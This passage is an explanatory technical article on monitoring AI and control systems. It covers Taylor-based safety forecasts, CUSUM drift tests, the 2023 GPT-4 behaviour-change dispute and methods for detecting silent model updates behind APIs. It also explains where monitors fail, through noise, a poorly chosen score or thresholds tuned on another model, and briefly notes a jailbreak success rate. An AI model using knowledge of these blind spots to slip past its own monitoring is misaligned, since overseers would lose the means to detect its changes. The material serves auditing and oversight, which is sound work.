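The observer also supplies a safety measure, which is calculated from the state and is negative when the state is unsafe. For a car that must stay half a metre from the wall, the measure could be the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m.

### Extrapolating from past differences

Suppose a sensor measures a car's distance to an obstacle once a second.

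| Time | Distance | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | | |
| 1 s | 9.4 m | −0.6 | |
| 2 s | 8.6 m | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 s | 7.6 m | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The first difference divided by the time between readings estimates the velocity, the first derivative in time. The second difference divided by the square of that time estimates the acceleration. If the second difference stays at −0.2, the next first differences will be −1.2 and −1.4, so the forecast is 6.4 m and then 5.0 m. A forecast that uses only the latest velocity gives 6.6 m and then 5.6 m. If the car must stay at least 5.5 m away, only the forecast that includes acceleration produces a warning at this point.

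Henzinger and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near one moment from its derivatives at that moment:

x(t + s) ≈ x(t) + s · x′(t) + (s²/2) · x″(t) + …

The degree, l, is the number of derivatives included in the expansion. The monitor stores the latest l + 1 readings, estimates the derivatives from their differences, and calculates the expansion for each of the next h moments. It then computes the safety measure for every predicted state and warns if any value is below zero.

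With simple backward differences, this formula gives 6.5 m and 5.2 m for the example, slightly more than the forecast above, because −1.0 is the average velocity over the last second and the car is already moving at −1.1 by the end of it. More frequent readings reduce this error.

#### The error bound

If τ is the time between readings, the error of a forecast m readings ahead is at most about

B · (mτ)^(l+1) / (l+1)! + a term proportional to τ

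where B is the largest value that the next derivative, the first one left out of the expansion, reaches during the forecast period. At degree 2 that derivative is the rate at which the acceleration changes. If B is 10 m/s³, the first term is 0.21 m for a forecast half a second ahead and 1.67 m for a full second. Doubling the look-ahead makes this term eight times larger.

The proof requires the state to follow a curve with l + 1 continuous derivatives. A controller that slams on the brakes violates this condition. The monitor still produces a forecast in such cases, but the bound no longer applies. An outside observer also cannot know B, because it depends on what the controller is about to do. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing a look-ahead than as a safety guarantee.

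### Tests on a racing car and a fighter jet

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. The first simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay more than 0.5 m from the edge of the track, with readings every 0.01 seconds. For the car, they used 70 controllers with conventional steering rules rather than neural networks. Of these, 54 followed a planned path and 16 steered towards the widest gap. The second simulated a simplified F-16 jet that had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet, with readings every 0.033 seconds.

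The comparison method was time-to-collision, a common measure in research on self-driving cars. It assumes that the vehicle will continue in a straight line at its current velocity, so it is equivalent to a Taylor expansion of degree 1. The table gives the results for the racing car, with every simulation step counted separately.

| Controllers | Look-ahead | Unsafe cases predicted, Taylor | Unsafe cases predicted, time-to-collision | False alarm rate, Taylor | False alarm rate, time-to-collision |
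|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Path-following | 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Gap-following | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Gap-following | 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The Taylor monitor missed fewer unsafe cases in every row. It also raised fewer false alarms for the path-following cars, but more for the gap-following ones, whose paths are less smooth. For those cars, 64% of its warnings at one second were false, even though about 13% of the steps were unsafe.

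For the jet, neither method missed any unsafe cases, and the Taylor monitor raised far fewer false alarms. The exact rates are doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. The Taylor monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.1% when calculated from the counts, but the stated rate is 1.1%.

Adding more derivatives improved the forecasts only up to a point. Degree 2 was the most accurate for the car and degree 3 for the jet. For gap-following cars, degree 1 was slightly better when predicting more than 0.8 seconds ahead. Speed is not an obstacle, since the calculation took about 2 milliseconds or less on a personal computer.

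### Why differencing amplifies noise

In the example with the obstacle, the two-second forecast can be written directly in terms of the last three readings:

6 × 7.6 − 8 × 8.6 + 3 × 9.4 = 5.0

If each reading can be off by up to 0.05 m, the forecast can be off by up to (6 + 8 + 3) × 0.05 = 0.85 m. This happens when the errors alternate in sign, such as too high, too low, too high. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the forecast's standard deviation is about 0.52 m, roughly ten times that of a single reading.

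Subtracting two nearly equal distances leaves a small number, but the errors in the readings remain and can add up. An error of 0.05 m is under 1% of the latest distance. The first difference can be off by 0.1 m, or 10% of its value. The second difference can be off by 0.2 m, which is as large as the difference itself, so the observer can't be sure that the car is accelerating.

Taking readings more often makes the noise worse. *Differentiation methods as a systematic uncertainty source in equation discovery* (2025) describes the trade-off for a central difference, which estimates a derivative from one reading on each side. With a step of size h and constants k and c, the total error is approximately

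k · h² + c/h

The first term comes from treating a curve as a straight line, and the second from noise. Halving the step cuts the first to a quarter but doubles the second. For a second derivative, the noise term grows even faster, in proportion to 1/h².

This is a serious limitation for the racing-car monitor. At degree 2, a forecast 50 readings ahead multiplies the last three readings by 1,301, −2,550 and 1,250, so an error of one millimetre in each could shift the predicted position by 5.1 m, about ten times the track's safety margin of 0.5 m. The same errors would shift a forecast from velocity alone by at most 0.1 m. The monitor's good results therefore suggest that the simulated readings were almost exact. Henzinger and colleagues leave numerical instability and systems with random behaviour to future work.

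#### Smoothing and learned forecasts

Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods*, call finite differences one of the worst choices for real data. They recommend using a model of the system's dynamics where a good one exists, but someone observing a black-box system doesn't have one. For noisy data without a model, they find that no method is foolproof.

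The Savitzky–Golay filter, an alternative that *Numerical differentiation* describes as widely used, fits a polynomial to a moving window of readings and takes the derivative of the fitted curve. In the obstacle example, a straight line fitted to all four readings has a slope of −0.8 m/s. Errors of 0.05 m in the readings can change this slope by at most 0.04 m/s, compared with 0.1 m/s for the last first difference. But the slope matches the car's velocity in the middle of the window, 1.5 seconds earlier, and the car is now approaching at 1.1 m/s. Smoothing reduces false alarms from noise but delays the warning.

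An observer with records of past runs can instead learn to forecast from them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) fits a linear model that predicts an aircraft's future state from its last three outputs. If the training readings are noisy, the model can give them smaller weights than a Taylor expansion would. The monitor converts the prediction into a calibrated p-value and alerts the pilot when the p-value exceeds a miss rate chosen in advance. The calibration can fail when new flights differ from the recorded ones.

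### Small changes that last

Derivatives are also poor at detecting a small drop that persists. Suppose a classifier's daily mean confidence is normally 0.90, then falls to 0.88 and stays there. The daily difference is −0.02 once and zero afterwards. If the daily mean normally has a standard deviation of 0.01, a one-day fall of 0.02 or more happens by chance about 8% of the time, so an observer who looks only at daily differences would probably dismiss it.

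Kaakai and Raffi explain that one wrong output rarely causes an accident by itself in a well-designed industrial system. The longer a model keeps failing, however, the more likely another part is to fail during the same period.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are large enough to notice. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. To detect a fall, the observer calculates

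Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + μ − k − xₜ)

Here xₜ is today's value, μ is the normal mean and k is the slack, the largest deviation that the test ignores. The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit H.

With a slack of 0.01, each day at 0.88 adds 0.90 − 0.01 − 0.88 = 0.01.

| Day after the drop | Mean confidence | Change from the day before | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
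| 1 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 |

The sum reaches a limit of 0.05 on the fifth day. The rule in JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* signals only when the sum exceeds the limit, so the alarm would come on the sixth day. On a normal day the sum falls by 0.01 on average, so random dips soon cancel out. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't hide a later decline.

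The slack of 0.01 is half the drop that the test is meant to detect. This puts the dividing line at 0.89, midway between the old mean and the new one. If the daily values are normally distributed, a value below 0.89 is more likely under the new mean than under the old one. A drop of 0.005, to 0.895, would be smaller than the slack, so the sum would tend to return to zero and the test could take a very long time to detect the drop.

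#### Delay and false alarms

Designers often describe this trade-off by the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the test signals. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a shift. If the daily means are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, a standard approximation gives these figures for a slack of 0.01:

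| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a fall to 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | About nine months | 2.7 days |
| 0.03 | Over five years | 3.7 days |
| 0.05 | About 300 years | 5.7 days |

A slightly longer delay results in far fewer false alarms, but the figures depend heavily on the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.02 instead, the limit of 0.05 produces a false alarm about every ten weeks. The observer must therefore measure normal variation before choosing a limit.

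### Which outputs suit each tool

Extrapolation suits quantities that change smoothly and have a known limit, such as position, altitude or temperature, if the readings are accurate and frequent. CUSUM suits noisy measurements that normally vary around a stable mean, such as daily confidence, the share of posts flagged or the share of requests refused.

Large changes and broken limits are also different kinds of evidence. A sudden jump between commands may be harmless, while a gradual movement can still exceed what a robot's joints allow. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) checks the planned movements of learned robot controllers and records large changes separately from broken limits.

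To calculate how fast a system's text answers change over time, an observer first has to reduce each answer to a number. This could be the answer's length, or a 1 or 0 for whether it is correct or whether it is a refusal. Text has no natural derivative in time, because an observer can't subtract one answer from another and there is no answer halfway between them.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this reduction and notes that no single score fits every purpose. The observer can then apply CUSUM or a similar test to the series of scores, but the test can detect only changes that affect the chosen score. If a model starts giving wrong dates in answers of the usual length, a monitor of answer length will miss the errors. Xie also notes that successive interactions are often dependent, because users react to earlier answers. False-alarm rates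 calculated for independent values, like those in the table above, may therefore be wrong.

For some systems, a sequence of named states works better than a number. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a self-driving car's situation in symbols and estimates the probability that it will lead to a violation. In simulated traffic, it warned of every violation in the evaluated cases, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, compared with the one second tested on the racing car. But the scenarios were chosen because they led to violations, so the result doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

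CUSUM can also work within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens a language model produces between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. A version of CUSUM that used 33 measurements per token and assumed they were normally distributed took 41 tokens to raise the alarm. A small neural network that learned how to accumulate the evidence was much faster. The usual formula therefore works poorly when the measurements don't follow the distribution it assumes.

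Settings chosen for one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o mini, then applied it unchanged to conversations in which two other models gradually got worse. The rule detected the decline in six of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16 respectively, but raised false alarms in six and three of 12 stable conversations. In ordinary long conversations, performance began to fall from the first turn, so there was no healthy period from which to calculate the normal mean.

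## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of change in a commercial language model relies on simple scores, such as whether an answer is correct or how long it is. In the spring of 2023, users began to complain that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. OpenAI denied making it less capable on purpose. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) quotes Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, suggesting that heavy users start noticing problems they hadn't seen before.

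*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered developers both dated versions of each model, so it was already known that the models had changed. The paper examined how their answers to the same prompts differed.

### Tasks and measures

Each task had its own main measure, such as accuracy or the share of questions that the model answered directly. Chen and colleagues also recorded verbosity, the average length of a response in characters, and overlap, the share of prompts for which the two versions gave the same final answer. The revised paper reports mismatch, the share of prompts for which the final answers differed.

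The table gives the main measure for six of the tasks in the revised paper.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy" numbers correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answering opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
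| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Solving visual puzzles | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The changes go in both directions, and some are hard to call better or worse. The models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so GPT-4's lower rate of answering them is probably an improvement. It also resisted a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, with its rate of direct answers falling from 78% in March to 31% in June.

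Mismatch can reveal changes that accuracy alone does not. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version must therefore have corrected some earlier mistakes or replaced some wrong answers with different wrong ones.

### The prime-number test

The most famous result came from a test that Chen and colleagues later changed. In the first preprint, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

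Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

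A test set with only primes can't distinguish a model that recognizes primes from one that calls everything prime. The October 2023 revision therefore added 500 composite numbers. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The version published in 2024 by the *Harvard Data Science Review* has the same figures. That version's abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024).

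The next table compares GPT-4 with three simple rules. GPT-4's scores on composites can be calculated from the other two columns if the 500 primes and its answers to them stayed the same.

| | Primes only | Composites only | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
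| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

If a model switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on the first test but stays at 50% on the balanced one. GPT-4's June results are very close to those of a model that always answers "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation doesn't fully account for the 33-point fall on the balanced set. The fall may be partly because some composites are much easier to recognize than others. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or 5. If Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from this range, a rule that looked only at the last digit would have matched the March version's 84% accuracy. Their examples fit this explanation. The March version correctly identified 16,450 and 9,175 as composite, but called 4,323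 prime although it is divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites had no factors below 30, so none could be recognized from the last digit, and the March version almost always called them prime.

The match could be a coincidence, and the March version may also have used other clues. But the remaining fall is only weak evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability to test for primes, because the March version may have had little of that ability.

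The two sides also disagreed about the March version's reasoning. It typically listed a number's possible factors and said that none divided it, which Narayanan and Kapoor called pretending to check. The revised paper includes other responses that give a quotient for each division, which looks more like real checking. However, in the response for 4,323, GPT-4 wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", when there is no remainder. This suggests that GPT-4 sometimes wrote down a predetermined result regardless of the arithmetic.

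### When GPT-4 stopped showing its work

The average length of GPT-4's responses to the prime questions fell from 821 characters in March to 3.8 in June, about the length of "[No]". The prompt still asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version gave the answer without any. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result.

A second arithmetic test, also added in the revision, gives better evidence of what this change did. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the happy numbers in a short range, such as 3,904 to 3,912, with and without the instruction to think step by step.

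| GPT-4's accuracy | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the June version's failure to write out the steps when asked.

Scores on this test should also be compared with the score for a constant answer. About a third of the ranges contained exactly one happy number, so always answering "1" would have scored about 33%. The June version gave that answer about three-quarters of the time and scored 35.2%, barely better. The March version was right on five questions out of six, more than any constant answer could achieve. It could therefore do the task when prompted to reason. The June version didn't do it with the same prompt, though it may have been able to with a different one.

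### Code that the grader could not run

The programming test consisted of 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Chen and colleagues submitted each answer to the site's automatic judge exactly as the model wrote it. The judge accepts an answer if the code runs and passes its tests.

The June versions tended to put three backticks before and after the code, formatting that chat windows use to display code in a separate box. Backticks aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected these answers even if the code between them was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first preprint didn't evaluate whether the code was correct. Strictly speaking, the judge did test for correctness, but answers with backticks failed before their code could be tested.

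For the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again.

| Accepted by the judge | As written, March | As written, June | Cleaned, March | Cleaned, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

With the formatting removed, GPT-4's apparent decline becomes an improvement. But the prompt had told the models to generate only code, and the March version of GPT-4 followed that instruction while the June version mostly didn't. The first pair of columns therefore reflects a real change in how well GPT-4 followed the instruction, but it isn't a measure of programming skill.

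A change in format can also make a model look better. The Wikipedia questions went through LangChain, a framework for building software on language models, which expected each response in a particular format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the correct answer but LangChain could not parse it. If this happened often, much of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% came from better formatting rather than from GPT-4 getting better at finding answers.

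The revised paper contains another fragile grader. To measure how well GPT-4 followed instructions, Chen and colleagues asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" where the March version wrote "[yes]". Most people would accept either answer. The results for other instructions in the same test are better evidence of a decline. When told not to use the word "sorry" or the phrase "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

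### Changed behaviour and changed ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They explain that a model acquires its abilities mainly in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat for each update. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper stage of further training. An update is therefore much more likely to change behaviour than to remove an ability, although fine-tuning can suppress an ability so that the usual prompts no longer bring it out.

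An outside observer sees only a model's behaviour. A model that solves a class of new problems with any prompt has the ability to solve them, but a model that fails with one prompt might succeed with another. Evidence that an ability has disappeared therefore requires many different prompts, and even then is never conclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first preprint contained no good evidence of lost ability. Their claim that all four versions were equally bad at recognizing primes also describes behaviour with one kind of prompt.

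"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" concluded that the models' behaviour had changed substantially and that users should monitor it, a more modest claim than many headlines made. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. OpenAI acknowledged in a July 2023 update to a blog post that performance may get worse on some tasks even when most measures improve.

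The distinction may not matter much to a user whose software breaks. A program that runs GPT-4's code automatically would have worked about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June, even though the code had probably improved. The developer could fix this by stripping the backticks, but only after finding the cause. A researcher who used GPT-4 to answer opinion polls would have lost most of the data in June because the model began to reply that it had no personal opinions.

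Dated versions let developers keep using the old model while they test the new one, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept each version available for only a few months. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought people were just noticing more of its flaws. He still thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story, because developers can't build dependable software on a model that changes without documentation.

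### Designing a test to repeat

The dispute shows that a test for comparing successive versions of a model should have a balanced mix of right answers, and that the observer should report the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Balance isn't enough if a shortcut gives away many of the answers, as the last digit does for composite numbers. It also helps to report accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", because a shift from "yes" to "no" then appears as a loss in the first group and a gain in the second.

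A fixed probe should keep the same prompt, system prompt, temperature and maximum response length. Even then, the same settings can affect two versions differently. GPT-3.5's reasoning about happy numbers was more than 60% longer in June, and the model sometimes reached the length limit before answering. The observer should count such cases separately from wrong answers.

Repeated samples show how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. On the opinion poll, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random variation can explain only a fraction of the 27%.

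The observer should also compare the answers question by question. On the cleaned code, GPT-4 went from 26 correct solutions out of 50 to 35. Those totals could mean that nine problems went from wrong to right and none went the other way, and such a one-sided result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They could also mean that 20 improved and 11 got worse, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

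An observer should also test the grader by adding backticks to some correct answers, changing their capitals or putting a sentence in front of them, and checking whether the grades change. If they do, it is best to keep the raw responses and grade them twice, once strictly and once after removing harmless differences in format. The strict grade measures whether existing software would still work, and the lenient one measures whether the answers are right. It also helps to ask each question with several prompts, because a fall in the score with only one of them suggests a change in behaviour.

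In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed contamination among the main problems in evaluating language models. A model may have seen the test questions in training and memorized the answers. The risk is greater for tests repeated over years, because a later version of a model may have trained on questions published after an earlier version was trained. Chen and colleagues used recent LeetCode problems to reduce this risk, but they published their data, so anyone repeating the test today would need new questions.

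A test with all these precautions takes thousands of queries and some human checking, which is too much to repeat every hour. An observer can first use tests that take far less work to check only whether the model has changed, and run the full benchmark when one of them suggests that it has.

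## Detecting a changed model behind an API

A simple check only has to establish whether a service still runs the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to compare the service's answers to some prompts with answers from a reference. If the model's weights are public, the reference can be a copy the observer runs. For a closed model, it usually has to be the same service at an earlier date, so the observer can detect a change but can't tell whether the service ran the right model to begin with.

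Accuracy on short questions is a poor test of whether the model behind an API has changed. Auditors usually record only the model's most likely answer, so they miss changes in how often the less likely answers occur. Those changes matter to anyone who samples at a normal temperature.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare the two sets of answers by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To score how similar two answers are, they use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose a prompt gets two answers of three tokens from each source:

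| Reference | Service |
|---|---|
| a small bank | a large bank |
| a small firm | the large firm |

The two reference answers agree in two positions, and the two service answers agree in one. The four pairs that take one answer from each source agree in 2, 0, 1 and 1 positions, an average of one. The MMD is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. With real samples, a permutation test shows whether the value is larger than chance would produce.

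Counting only identical answers would in principle detect any difference between two models, given enough samples. But long answers sampled at temperature 1 almost never repeat, so a small sample contains almost no matches. The Hamming kernel works with far fewer answers, but it only compares how often each token occurs at each position, so it misses differences in which tokens occur together. For example, if one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bike" half the time, and another does the same with "red bike" and "blue car", the MMD between them is zero.

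Gao and colleagues tested the method on altered versions of five open models, using the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. Some versions had quantized weights, and others added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the share of real changes it detects) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

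An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model at one provider. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar. The test accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and it flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including every one at Perplexity.

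Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, but all its endpoints passed, so a pass doesn't prove that a provider didn't change the weights. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and add that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the method less effective. For smaller models, the test's power to detect quantization stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which a test at the 0.05 level would achieve by chance. The paper also found that the MMD between two copies of one model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider. The difference between these results and the 77.4% suggests that the test's power depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

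### Comparing the logprobs of one token

An observer who sees only a model's answers would need more than ten thousand of them to notice that a token's probability had risen from 30% to 31%, whereas a single logprob shows the rise directly, apart from numerical noise. Chauvin and colleagues based their method, logprob tracking, on this advantage.

The observer sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs that the service returns for the likeliest first tokens. After collecting several responses from each of two periods, the observer averages each token's logprob within each period and computes

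S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

where āᵢ is the average logprob of token i and n is the number of different tokens. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and average −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 now, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then turns S into a p-value. Services return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. The method gives it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher.

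#### Where the noise comes from

The variation between identical requests comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

The number of requests in a server's batch can change this order. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation on a single processor to changing batch sizes and proposed software that avoids it.

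This noise is harmless to most users, but it limits how small a change anyone can detect. It can also change systematically if a provider moves to new processors, so logprob tracking may raise an alarm even though the weights are the same. Chauvin and colleagues count such an alarm as a correct detection.

#### The TinyChange benchmark

The TinyChange benchmark measures how sensitive detection methods are to model changes, using 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. To make these versions, it fine-tunes a model for between 1 and 512 steps, removes between about a thousandth and all of its weights, or adds random noise to them.

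Logprob tracking distinguished the altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 87.8% for a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The uncertainty ranges for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap, but logprob tracking was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of a thousandth of the weights, while the algebra test was reliable only when about a sixteenth were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

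All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers. One step of LoRA changed the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, so there was less to detect.

At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions. These costs are for one request per prompt per hour. The AUROCs come from tests with ten responses per prompt from each version, so at this rate it takes ten hours to collect the new responses for one test. Collecting ten new responses every hour would raise the cost of logprob tracking to about $1.40 a year.

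#### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared the 24 most recent responses with the 24 before them and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule excludes the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

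The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two are probably duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model. Thirty-four of the 37 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

There is no independent record to check these reports against. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because the thresholds were strict, most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody outside the companies knows what changed.

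### Border inputs

Most services don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the first token of each answer.

A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, a model normally returns the same first token every time. For a border input, numerical noise determines which of the tied tokens the model returns, so the output varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

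An observer can find border inputs without any knowledge of the model by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Three draws from two equally likely tokens all agree a quarter of the time, so this search misses one border input in four, which matters little if there are plenty. In laboratory tests on nine open models, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts per model.

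Exact ties between logits can occur because computers store logits with limited precision. In one common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so two similar logits can easily round to the same value. Without rounding, logits could take any value and exact ties should almost never happen.

#### Why ties make small changes visible

B3IT relies on a derivative with respect to the model's parameters. An outside observer can't change the parameters, but the provider does when it updates the model. The observer can choose prompts whose answers are especially sensitive to these changes.

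Suppose an update moves the parameters a small distance ε in a direction h. The token probabilities then move by about ε · Jh, where J is the Jacobian of the token probabilities with respect to the parameters. The observer sees only random draws, so this shift has to stand out from sampling noise. Chauvin and colleagues show that the difficulty of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

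SNR²(h) = hᵀ Jᵀ F⁻¹ J h

Here F is the covariance matrix of a single draw, which describes the sampling noise. Because the probabilities come from a softmax at temperature T, the same quantity equals

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ J_z h

where J_z contains the derivatives of the logits instead of the probabilities, and Σ is the covariance matrix with every token included.

With only two tokens this becomes simple enough to calculate by hand. Let g be the gap between their logits, p the probability of the first token, and g′ the rate at which the gap changes as the parameters move in direction h. Then

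SNR² = (g′)² · p(1 − p) / T²

The table gives its value when g′ is 1.

| Temperature | Tied tokens (g = 0) | A gap of 1 (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

When the tokens are tied, p stays at one half and p(1 − p) at one quarter at any temperature, so the ratio p(1 − p)/T² grows without limit as T falls. If there is a gap g between them, the less likely token's probability is about exp(−g/T), which shrinks far faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. The model then gives the same answer before and after a small update, and the observer can't detect the change.

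Lowering the temperature greatly reduces the number of queries needed to detect a change. Suppose an update creates a gap of 0.01 between the logits of two tied tokens, and the observer wants the chances of a false alarm and of a missed change to be at most 5% each. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the observer needs roughly 430,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and about 45 answers are enough.

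An update that raised both logits by exactly the same amount would leave the tie intact, because g′ would be zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that almost no direction h makes g′ zero. The proof covers small changes in the weights and only the first token of the answer.

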